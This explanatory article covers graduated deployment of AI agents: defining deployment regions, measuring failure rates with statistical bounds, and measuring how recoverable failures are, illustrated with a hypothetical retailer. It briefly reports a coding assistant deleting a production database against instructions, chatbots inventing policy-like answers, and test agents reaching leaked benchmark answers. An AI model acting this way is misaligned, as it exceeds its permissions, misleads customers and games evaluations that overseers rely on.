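# Graduated deployment of AI by domain: choosing where a system may act by its reliability and the recoverability of its failures

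## The decision about where to let an AI system act

Graduated deployment means putting an AI system to work in stages. An organisation starts with tasks and conditions where the system seldom fails, or where people can repair its failures, and expands its use to other tasks and conditions as evidence accumulates. The practice matters most for AI agents, which are usually built on a language model and act through software tools, so they can change records, move money or send messages themselves.

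A hypothetical online retailer wants an AI agent to run its customer service. The agent can answer questions about orders and policies, issue refunds, close accounts and send legal notices, such as a formal demand for an unpaid balance. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), Amazon's cloud division now sells customer-service agents that can predict returns and process refunds.

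The retailer cannot settle whether to deploy the agent with a single yes or no, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If the agent misstates a delivery date, a customer is irritated. If it wrongly refuses a refund, the company can pay the next day. If it wrongly closes an account, the company can reopen it for as long as it keeps the data. But if it wrongly sends a legal demand, an apology cannot undo that, and the recipient may already have hired a lawyer. The retailer therefore faces at least four decisions, and in practice more, because "refunds" covers both $15 to a customer of ten years' standing and $4,000 to an account opened yesterday.

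### The deployment region

Each of those decisions concerns a deployment region, which is the combination of tasks, users, operating conditions and permissions within which the organisation allows the system to act. For the retailer, the task in one region might be refunding goods that arrived damaged, and the users might be private customers who have passed an identity check. The operating conditions would be office hours, with the payment system working normally and staff on duty. The system's permissions would be read access to the order history and use of a refund tool capped at $50.

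The definition should list permissions separately because telling an agent what to do is a weaker limit than removing its ability to do anything else. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) illustrates the alternative with an airline's support agent that has tools for looking up and refunding tickets but cannot reach the internet or run its own code. If the retailer's agent has no tool for sending legal notices, nobody needs to estimate how well it would obey a rule against sending them.

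A region is specific to one installation, so a vendor's test results cannot substitute for it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for banks, uses the deployed system as its unit of assessment, meaning the model together with its tools, credentials and settings. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than in a test environment with read-only access. The draft's "operating boundary" also includes how independently the agent works. Keeping independence separate is more convenient here, since a company may want to change it without changing the region.

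Every region needs a fallback for when the agent reaches its edge, such as a safe stop, a simpler system (a menu of fixed replies, say) or a person who takes over. In customer service, California businesses must, from January 1, 2027, try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reported. But a person is not necessarily a good fallback. Where an agent handles whole tasks and calls for help when unsure, Hsu and colleagues locate the risk in the handoff, because a supervisor who has watched a competent system for weeks tends to grow slow and inattentive. If the retailer has no staff at night, its night-time region needs a different fallback from its daytime one, even if everything else is the same.

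### Reliability, recoverability and severity

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly within a stated region. Its simplest measure is the probability of failure per task, p, which depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a retailer's AI agent refunds the right amount to the right customer but skips the identity check. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count that as a failure, because their definition covers unauthorised actions and policy breaches as well as wrong results. They would count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks the grounds for an answer and passes the case to a person. A retailer that scores those cases the opposite way will get a different p from the same records.

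Recoverability, r, is the probability that a failure, once it has happened, will be detected and repaired before its harm becomes permanent. Even when an action can be reversed, someone has to notice the mistake first, and Kaffes points out in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that noticing an agent's mistake can take hours or days. If the retailer can reopen any account within thirty days but the customers it cuts off go elsewhere without complaining, r is still low.

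Human approval does not make an action easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by how the tool works and how hard the action is to roll back, regardless of who authorised it. A manager who reads each legal notice can stop a wrong one from going out, but a notice is no easier to take back because a manager approved it.

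Severity is how much harm a failure does, and it is separate from reliability and recoverability. The frequencies in this table are made up to illustrate that no column can be inferred from the other two.

| Failure | How often | Can the company repair it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the wrong opening hours for a collection point | Often | No, the customer has already made the trip | Slight |
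| A refund comes out three dollars short | Rarely | Yes, by paying the difference | Slight |
| The agent closes a small trader's account by mistake | Often | Yes, if someone notices before the trader runs out of stock | Serious |
| A legal demand goes to someone who owes nothing | Rarely | No | Serious |

A company that sorted its tasks by severity alone would treat account closures and legal notices alike, and would overlook that it can watch for closures and reverse them quickly. If it sorted by reversibility alone, it would spend as much effort on opening hours as on legal demands.

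Answering questions can also do harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers have been making businesses pay for them. The retailer would do well to split its first task into telling customers where a parcel is and telling them what the company owes them.

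### What an organisation can graduate

The most obvious way to extend a deployment is to widen the region where the agent may act, first to damaged goods, then to late deliveries, then to refunds above $50. The company can also keep the region the same and change the agent's autonomy, or how independently it acts there. At the lowest setting, the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out. Above that, it acts after a person approves, and at the highest setting it acts alone. Alternatively, the company can change only the scale, which is the number of customers or tasks it sends through the agent.

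An agent's autonomy and the share of customers it serves can be set separately. The agent might draft replies for every customer, or issue refunds alone for one customer in a hundred. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework for training agents on the job that sets autonomy separately for each skill, so the same agent could pay small refunds by itself while only drafting legal notices. An agent with less autonomy can still pose more risk. Going by the type of action alone, Hsu and colleagues rank a fully autonomous agent that can only read records as safer than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

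They do interact, however. As autonomy increases, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, and Safin and Balta conclude that the agent's range of actions should then shrink to what it handles reliably without help. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes the same step from the designer's side. When nobody supervises individual actions, some of which may be irreversible, people must rely on the goals and constraints they set beforehand to get those actions right.

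An AI system's autonomy can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose the retailer requires a clerk to approve each refund, and after a month the clerk approves everything within two seconds. The agent is still configured to act only after approval. Hsu and colleagues would classify it by what the approval log shows, and if the clerk approves refunds reflexively, the agent is in effect working with much less supervision than its settings require. They suggest occasionally adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch.

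Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how people's habits change as they gain experience with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That interpretation is plausible for programmers, who can see the code taking shape and want it to work, but it is less clear that it would hold for a clerk with three hundred refunds to process.

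Scaling up a deployment can lower r even when the agent and its tasks stay the same, because failures grow in number and the capacity to repair them may not. If the retailer's staff can reopen twenty accounts a day, they can deal with twenty wrong closures but not with two thousand that one bad update caused overnight, so r falls even though the reopening procedure has not changed. Large deployments make such mass failures more likely because agents built on a common platform can share a fault. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a template that grants overly broad credentials and so affects every agent at once. Kaffes describes the real threat from agents as mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale".

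### Where the idea came from

The deployment region generalises the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, hours) in which a system is designed to work. The definition comes from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, and the British standards body BSI reproduces it in its vocabulary under *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the engineering reasons for such limits. Cameras may work poorly in low, bright sun, and a car takes longer to stop on ice. Hawkins's safety requirements have the same structure as a deployment region with a fallback. The developer must show that the car is safe inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum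 risk.

Regulators have since taken up the concept. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires manufacturers to describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic for which a system is meant.

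Safety engineering contributed the practice of requiring more reliability where more depends on it, which its standards express as safety integrity levels. The staged release comes from software development and graduates deployment by scale. A company sends a new version to a small share of users, watches for faults and rolls it back if it finds any.

Reversibility is also a well-known consideration in management. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told shareholders in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* that many decisions are reversible "two-way doors" and that a company should never use one decision process for everything. He had drawn the distinction in the previous year's letter, as Gupta (2017) noted in *Fortune*. Switching on an AI agent is nearly always a two-way door, since the retailer can switch it off again tomorrow, but the legal notices it sends in the meantime can't be undone.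 A manager who considers only whether the agent can be switched off will wrongly conclude that the whole experiment is reversible.

### Why an average success rate cannot settle it

Vendors and benchmarks commonly report the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. Suppose the retailer runs a trial of 1,000 requests: 900 questions, 80 refunds, 15 account closures and 5 legal notices. The agent gets 970 right, a success rate of 97%. That average doesn't show which tasks failed. All 30 failures could have been muddled answers about delivery times, or the agent could have botched 10 refunds, closed 15 wrong accounts and sent 5 wrong legal notices.

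The success rate also depends on the mix of work. If the system correctly answered another 1,000 easy questions, the rate would rise to 98.5%, but closures and notices would be just as dangerous as before.

When Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could see little of the systems its customers had built around the model. Even so, an average over such traffic almost entirely reflects actions that somebody could take back, and Anthropic warned that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

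An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that fails on specific, recognisable tasks with one that fails at random at the same rate. A retailer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it gets wrong, but has no way to tell which tasks to keep from the second. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including in simulated customer service with refunds, bookings and cancellations, where the most common violation was getting the money wrong. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers kept the safety score out of the overall reliability score so that good behaviour elsewhere could not hide a rare catastrophe. Hsu and colleagues similarly set pass-or-fail safety floors and deny a certificate to any agent that fails one, whatever its average.

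Even for a single task, the success rate an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. For the retailer, 90% might be enough for drafting refund decisions that a clerk actually reads. With the same success rate and no one checking, one legal notice in ten would be wrong.

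## Measuring reliability within one deployment region

To decide about damaged-goods refunds, the retailer needs a failure rate for those refunds alone. It defines the region, samples tasks from it, runs them repeatedly and with variations, counts the failures, and calculates how high the true failure rate could be given that count. The early steps matter most, because even ten thousand requests from the wrong kind of customer would not measure the rate the retailer needs.

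### Defining the region and drawing the sample

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general AI agents, which lack an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Besides being safer, a narrow region is easier to measure because an agent there can have all three. For the retailer's refund agent, the company can write down that skipping the identity check counts as a failure, use last year's requests to see what customers ask for, and control the tools.

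The sample should resemble the traffic the agent will get, which means drawing requests at random from the logs instead of letting engineers pick typical ones. The retailer can also run the agent in shadow mode, where it processes live requests and records what it would have done while staff still make the decisions. This works well for single decisions but less well for conversations, because a customer's second message depends on the reply to the first.

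An average can hide poor performance in particular conditions as well as on particular tasks. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested how many of the people in driving images an object detector found. It found 65% of nearly 25,000 people overall, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. This result shows that the detector does much worse in those conditions, but with only 22 people, it fits a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 43%.

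The records must also assign each case to the right region. When Herd and colleagues deliberately misfiled some clear-daytime results under fog, even a small number noticeably raised the fog score because there was little real fog data to dilute them. If the retailer's logs sometimes label late deliveries as damaged goods, the errors will most distort the score for its rarest category.

### Repeating and varying the tasks

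An agent built on a language model may succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. It may also fail when a customer words the request differently or a payment service times out. Rabanser and colleagues made the fullest published attempt to measure these problems, splitting reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it captures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed |
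| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with new wording, changed data formats and failing tools | Success rate under the change, divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

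The consistency score also reflects whether the agent follows similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions.

The consistency formula heavily penalizes mixed results on a task. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its results are consistent. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, an error that Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, explains and corrects.

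The researchers tested their 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, with random variation turned down as far as each model allowed. They also rewrote each instruction in five ways with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of dates and field names, and made tool calls fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

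### What the tests found

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to wording. In Princeton's results, they kept 76% to 96% of their normal success rate when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

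Calibration, which is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate, with an 80% success rate, scored only 0.54.

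Even so, agents fail less often than they did two years ago. The researchers designed the reliability scores to be separate from accuracy, so the 15 agents' success rates ran from 17% to 80% while their reliability scores ran only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent succeeded at 28% of its tasks and still scored 0.76. The retailer therefore can't read a score of 0.87 as a 13% failure rate. It needs to measure p itself, and should use the four dimensions to learn what kinds of failures make up p.

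Scores also differ between types of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team tried only one set of surrounding software for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and turning down the agents' randomness may have made them look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, which a retailer paying refunds should expect.

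The team also found that some agents could reach the answers to GAIA, either in a file that the test software left accessible or on websites that had copied the benchmark. A retailer could easily make the same mistake in an in-house test that uses last year's refund requests. If the order history shows that a clerk paid the refund, the agent can just copy the clerk's decision.

### Newer models on easy questions

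The 15 models in that study date from May 2026 or earlier. For newer ones, the best evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row.

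The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Small differences in single-try accuracy also became much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 when all 16 answers had to be right.

These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their earlier test models had got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects, which matter less to an agent that reads text than to one that judges photographs of damaged goods. Individual human testers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, less than the top models did on a single try.

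The results suggest that consistency can improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% of families fully right, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74%. This is compatible with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, since a model can get more whole families right just by becoming more accurate. Scores also depend on settings. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92% to 74% when the researchers had it reason less before answering, which a company might do to save money. Pan and colleagues therefore call for new tests whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change.

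### How errors add up over many steps

Many agent tasks are chains of steps that must all go right. Processing a refund might mean identifying the customer, finding the order, reading the policy, checking a photograph and paying the right amount. If each step succeeds with probability q, and the steps are independent, then n steps all succeed with probability qⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of its steps right. Its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

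Correlated errors usually make the completion rate higher than this formula gives, although Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. Suppose that half of the retailer's cases are simple and the agent never errs on them, while on the other half it gets 90% of steps right. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes every simple case and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% of all cases, compared with 36% under the formula. The rate is higher because when errors cluster in the same cases, more of the other cases have none. Cascades make a failed task worse, but they can't cause a task to fail unless it already contains an error.

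The formula is also too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct its own mistakes, since a wrong step then needn't lead to a wrong result. It is too optimistic if later steps are harder than the ones the company measured, as they may be when a conversation grows long and confusing. It is safer to measure whole tasks from start to finish and use the formula only as a warning about long ones.

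On the exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of questions correctly on a single try. If all 16 answers to a family's four questions were independent, it would get about 49% of families fully right, but it got 80.5%. Most of the gap arises because repeated runs of the same question tend to agree. Different questions within a family behaved almost independently. Kelly and colleagues used the model's record on repeated runs of single questions, assumed independence only between the four questions, and predicted 77.4%, close to the actual figure. Passing one question therefore gives little assurance about a slightly different one.

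Correlated failures are harmful when a company uses one agent to check another. If each agent misses 5% of errors independently, both miss only 0.25%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so the two rates can't be multiplied. Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant.

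### Putting a bound on the failure rate

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 300 refund requests and finds no failures. The true failure rate is probably still above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

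If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n. One failure in 3,000 trials therefore supports an upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate, and the retailer would need about 4,700 trials with only one failure to support 0.1%. The retailer should fix the number of trials beforehand, because a company that keeps testing until the figures look good enough will sometimes approve an agent that was merely lucky.

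The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs usually aren't. If the retailer runs 30 requests ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 different requests. In the worst case, where every request always turns out the same way, a record with no failures supports a bound of 10% instead of 1%. Repeated runs can show whether an agent is erratic, but the retailer needs new requests to lower the bound. By the same reasoning, even a flawless score on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks would support a bound of only about 11%.

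At low failure rates, grading errors can outnumber the agent's own. A reviewer who misses half of the failures will halve the measured failure rate, and one who wrongly marks 1 in 500 good refunds as a failure will make a 0.1% failure rate look like 0.3%. Before paying for thousands of trials, the retailer should have two people independently grade the same few hundred cases and see how often they disagree.

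Rare tasks are the hardest to test, and failures in some of them do the most harm. If the retailer sends 40 legal notices a month, it needs more than six years to collect 3,000 real ones. Proving a self-driving car safe by counting miles poses the same problem on a larger scale. The retailer can test the agent on invented notices, but the bound then applies only to those, and someone has to argue that the real ones are similar.

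### The cost of many regions

Every region needs its own evidence. If the retailer splits its customer service into 20 regions and wants to support a claim that the failure rate in each is at most 0.1%, it needs 3,000 trials without a failure in each region, or 60,000 in total.

A region whose true failure rate is just above 0.1% still has a 5% chance of passing its 3,000 trials by luck. If all 20 regions were like that, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would pass. To reduce that chance to 5%, the retailer would need about 6,000 failure-free trials per region, or 120,000 in total.

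Not every region needs such a strict standard. If a 5% failure rate is acceptable for questions about opening hours, 60 trials are enough. The retailer can also limit the number of regions by splitting them only where it expects failure rates or the consequences of failure to differ. Refunds for shoes and shirts can probably share a region, while refunds to new accounts probably need their own.

Drawing a region's boundaries after testing can make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 refunds and gets 10 wrong at random. An analyst then sorts the refunds into 20 equal groups by product type. On average, 12 of the groups will contain no failures by chance. The rule of three, applied to the 600 refunds in those groups, appears to support a failure rate below 0.5%, but the true rate there is 1%, the same as everywhere else.

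Looking for patterns in failures is still worthwhile, because it may well reveal a product type that confuses the agent. But a boundary drawn after seeing the results is only a hypothesis, and the retailer has to test it on new requests. Kelly and colleagues give a reason to be wary of such patterns. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Excluding only that question would make the record perfect without showing what kind of question the model gets wrong.

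### Letting the system act only when it is confident

A company can draw boundaries by the system's confidence instead of by type of task. In this approach, called selective prediction, the system acts only on cases where its confidence passes a threshold and hands over the rest. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system handles, but the system then handles fewer cases. Plotting the error rate against the share of cases handled shows this tradeoff at each threshold.

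A hospital could let an AI sign off chest X-rays on its own when it is confident they are normal, and send the rest to a radiologist. Suppose the hospital tries this on 10,000 X-rays, of which 6,000 are normal and 4,000 are not. The figures below are invented to illustrate the tradeoff.

| Threshold | X-rays the AI signs off | Abnormal X-rays among them | Error rate among those signed off | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
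|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 0.75% |
| Loose | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 5% |

The last two columns measure different things. A hospital can judge how far to trust a signed-off X-ray by the error rate among those signed off, but a patient with a tumour cares about the share of abnormal X-rays the AI misses. With the loose threshold, the AI would halve the radiologists' workload but clear one sick patient in twenty. The error rate at the strict threshold is uncertain too, because 3 errors in 1,500 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. Choosing the threshold with the best result also draws the boundary after the fact, so the hospital should confirm its choice on new X-rays.

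The error rate depends on the patients as well as the AI. Suppose the hospital moves the same system, with the medium threshold, to a lung clinic where 8,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. If the AI treats each kind of X-ray as before, it will sign off 990 normal ones and 60 abnormal ones. The error rate among those it signs off rises from 1% to almost 6%. The clinic is a different deployment region and needs its own measurements.

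This works only if the system is more confident when it is right. Rabanser and colleagues drew the same kind of curve for their agents. On GAIA, most models gained modestly from setting aside the cases they were unsure of. On τ-bench, which is much closer to the retailer's work, most did no better than if they had set cases aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved modestly. The τ-bench result is imprecise because it comes from just 26 tasks, but it gives the retailer no reason to rely on its agent's confidence without testing it first.

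The exam results support the same conclusion, since most of the wrong answers reviewed expressed no doubt. Kelly and colleagues had a language model check these answers for expressions of doubt, and it found them in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They didn't check correct answers in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures whether doubt is a useful warning sign.

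Timing is a further obstacle for agents. An AI that reads X-rays can report its confidence before anyone acts on the result, but Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for a rating after the task was finished, when a real agent would already have paid the refund. The retailer would have to get the rating before the payment goes through and check, on requests the agent hasn't seen, that refunds with low ratings are wrong more often. If they aren't, the retailer is better off deciding which cases to hand over by facts it can verify, such as the size of the refund and the age of the account.

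## Measuring whether failures can be undone

The agent will make mistakes on some of the refunds it handles, however carefully the retailer chooses which ones to hand over to staff. The lasting harm from those mistakes depends on r, the probability of repairing a failure in time. To measure r, the retailer has to test its staff, backups and payment systems as well as the agent.

### The steps of a recovery

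To recover from a failure, a company has to notice it, stop it from spreading, restore the earlier state or compensate for the change, and check that the repair worked. It must finish all these steps within the recovery window, the period after the failure when repair is still possible. For a wrongly closed account, stopping the spread might mean pausing the agent's closure tool and holding the customer's open orders before another system cancels them.

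If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, r is the product of all four. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Account closed by mistake | Refund paid twice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | 95% | 20% |
| Staff stop the spread | 98% | 98% |
| Staff restore or compensate | 95% | 60% |
| The repair passes a check | 98% | 98% |
| All four steps succeed (r) | 87% | 12% |

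Customers complain about closed accounts, but few report money they shouldn't have received. If the retailer could reclaim every duplicate refund it noticed, r would rise only from 12% to 19%. If it instead noticed 90% of duplicate refunds, perhaps by comparing payments with orders every night, r would rise to 52%. When nobody notices an error, r is zero however good the backups are.

A step that succeeds too late also counts as a failure. Suppose the retailer keeps the data from closed accounts for 30 days and learns of wrong closures after 10 days on average. Customers who shop twice a year may still not notice until the data is gone. The retailer needs to know what share of wrong closures it catches early enough to repair, which the average doesn't show.

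### Estimating r from audits and drills

An incident log is a poor source for r because it contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If the log lists 50 failures and staff repaired 48 of them in time, r appears to be 96%. But if another 50 failures went unnoticed, the true figure is 48%.

The retailer can recheck a random sample of finished tasks to find the unnoticed failures, but it has to recheck many tasks when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1%, an audit of 1,000 tasks will turn up about 10 failures. If staff had already caught and repaired 6 of those, r could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

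The retailer can also run cheaper drills, planting wrong refunds and closures in test accounts without telling the staff who handle them, and timing each step of the recovery. The rule of three applies here too, so 60 successful recoveries in 60 independent drills support an r of at least 95%. But this bound covers only failures like the planted ones, and a company can't plant a failure it hasn't thought of. Drills are best used to test the repair steps, and audits to test detection.

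### Ways to undo an action

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment, such as last night's copy of the customer database. A version history records each change, so staff can reverse one without touching the rest. Some actions have an exact inverse, such as adding a tag to a customer's record and removing it. Others have no inverse, but the company can compensate for them, as when it cancels a courier booking and pays the fee.

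In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort agents' actions into those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. They prove that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the compensation that action requires. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. To make recovery easier, a company has to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or schedule the irreversible steps last.

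They also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their method undoes work only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which threw away 14.6 times as many steps.

### Compensating for a chain of actions

Many tasks change several systems in turn, and a failure halfway leaves them inconsistent. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a remedy called a saga, in which each step has a compensating action prepared in advance. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, to exchange a damaged lamp, a retailer's AI agent might reserve a replacement, refund a price difference and book a courier. If the courier booking fails,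 the agent reclaims the refund and then releases the replacement.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to groups of agents built on language models. In its main example, the agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Germany, and if one booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones. The system also keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model, and separate agents check new plans against the original constraints.

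The log matters because a model can't compensate for actions it has lost track of. In one test, the models had to replan trips to a wedding after a traffic accident at 1:00 PM. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 didn't adjust the driving time to account for the accident.

The evidence for SagaLLM is thin, consisting of four planning exercises that Chang and Geng ran in March 2025 without reporting success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic accident correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. None of the exercises required cancelling a real booking, so they don't show how often compensation works when a hotel refuses a refund.

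Sagas also don't solve the problem of detecting mistakes. Compensation starts only when a step fails or a check rejects the result. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and the payment goes through, nothing triggers a reversal unless a check compares the recipient with the order.

### Undo agents

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect the fault, diagnose it and attempt a fix, and an undo agent reverses fixes that make matters worse.

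Before each attempt, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses each command, starting with the newest. The system is designed to reject commands it can't reverse or replace them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

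The team tested the system on 13 repair problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With one attempt per problem, it solved 2. When it could try again, but only from the state the failed attempt had left, it solved 3. When it undid each failed attempt before trying again, it solved 9. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between 3 and 9 is strong evidence that failed repairs often make the next repair harder.

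The system also solved 9 of a second set of 18 problems, but that result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, it removed the fault the testers had planted by restarting a component, which wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

Chen and colleagues prove that an attempted repair can't leave the severity score higher than it was before. The proof assumes that every undo is exact, which they acknowledge is hard when an action affects anything outside the cloud system. It also covers only what the score measures, so a fix that corrupted customer records without raising an alert would stay in place. The proof doesn't cover harm during the attempt either. In one of their worked examples, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. People using the service might notice that intermediate state, even though the other agents don't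 see it.

The team also tested earlier steps of recovery separately. The system detected 91% of faults in one set of problems but correctly located only 51% in another. Detection was probably easier than it would be for the retailer, because a broken cloud service produces error messages, while a wrong refund usually doesn't.

### Requirements for exact restoration

The most detailed attempt to classify agents' actions by recoverability is a preprint that Two Much Labs, a small company in Singapore, released in November 2026. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

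- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The party responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that shows who changed a price, and what it was before, may satisfy the first requirement. But it doesn't give anyone permission to change the price back, and it can't help if a customer has already bought the item.

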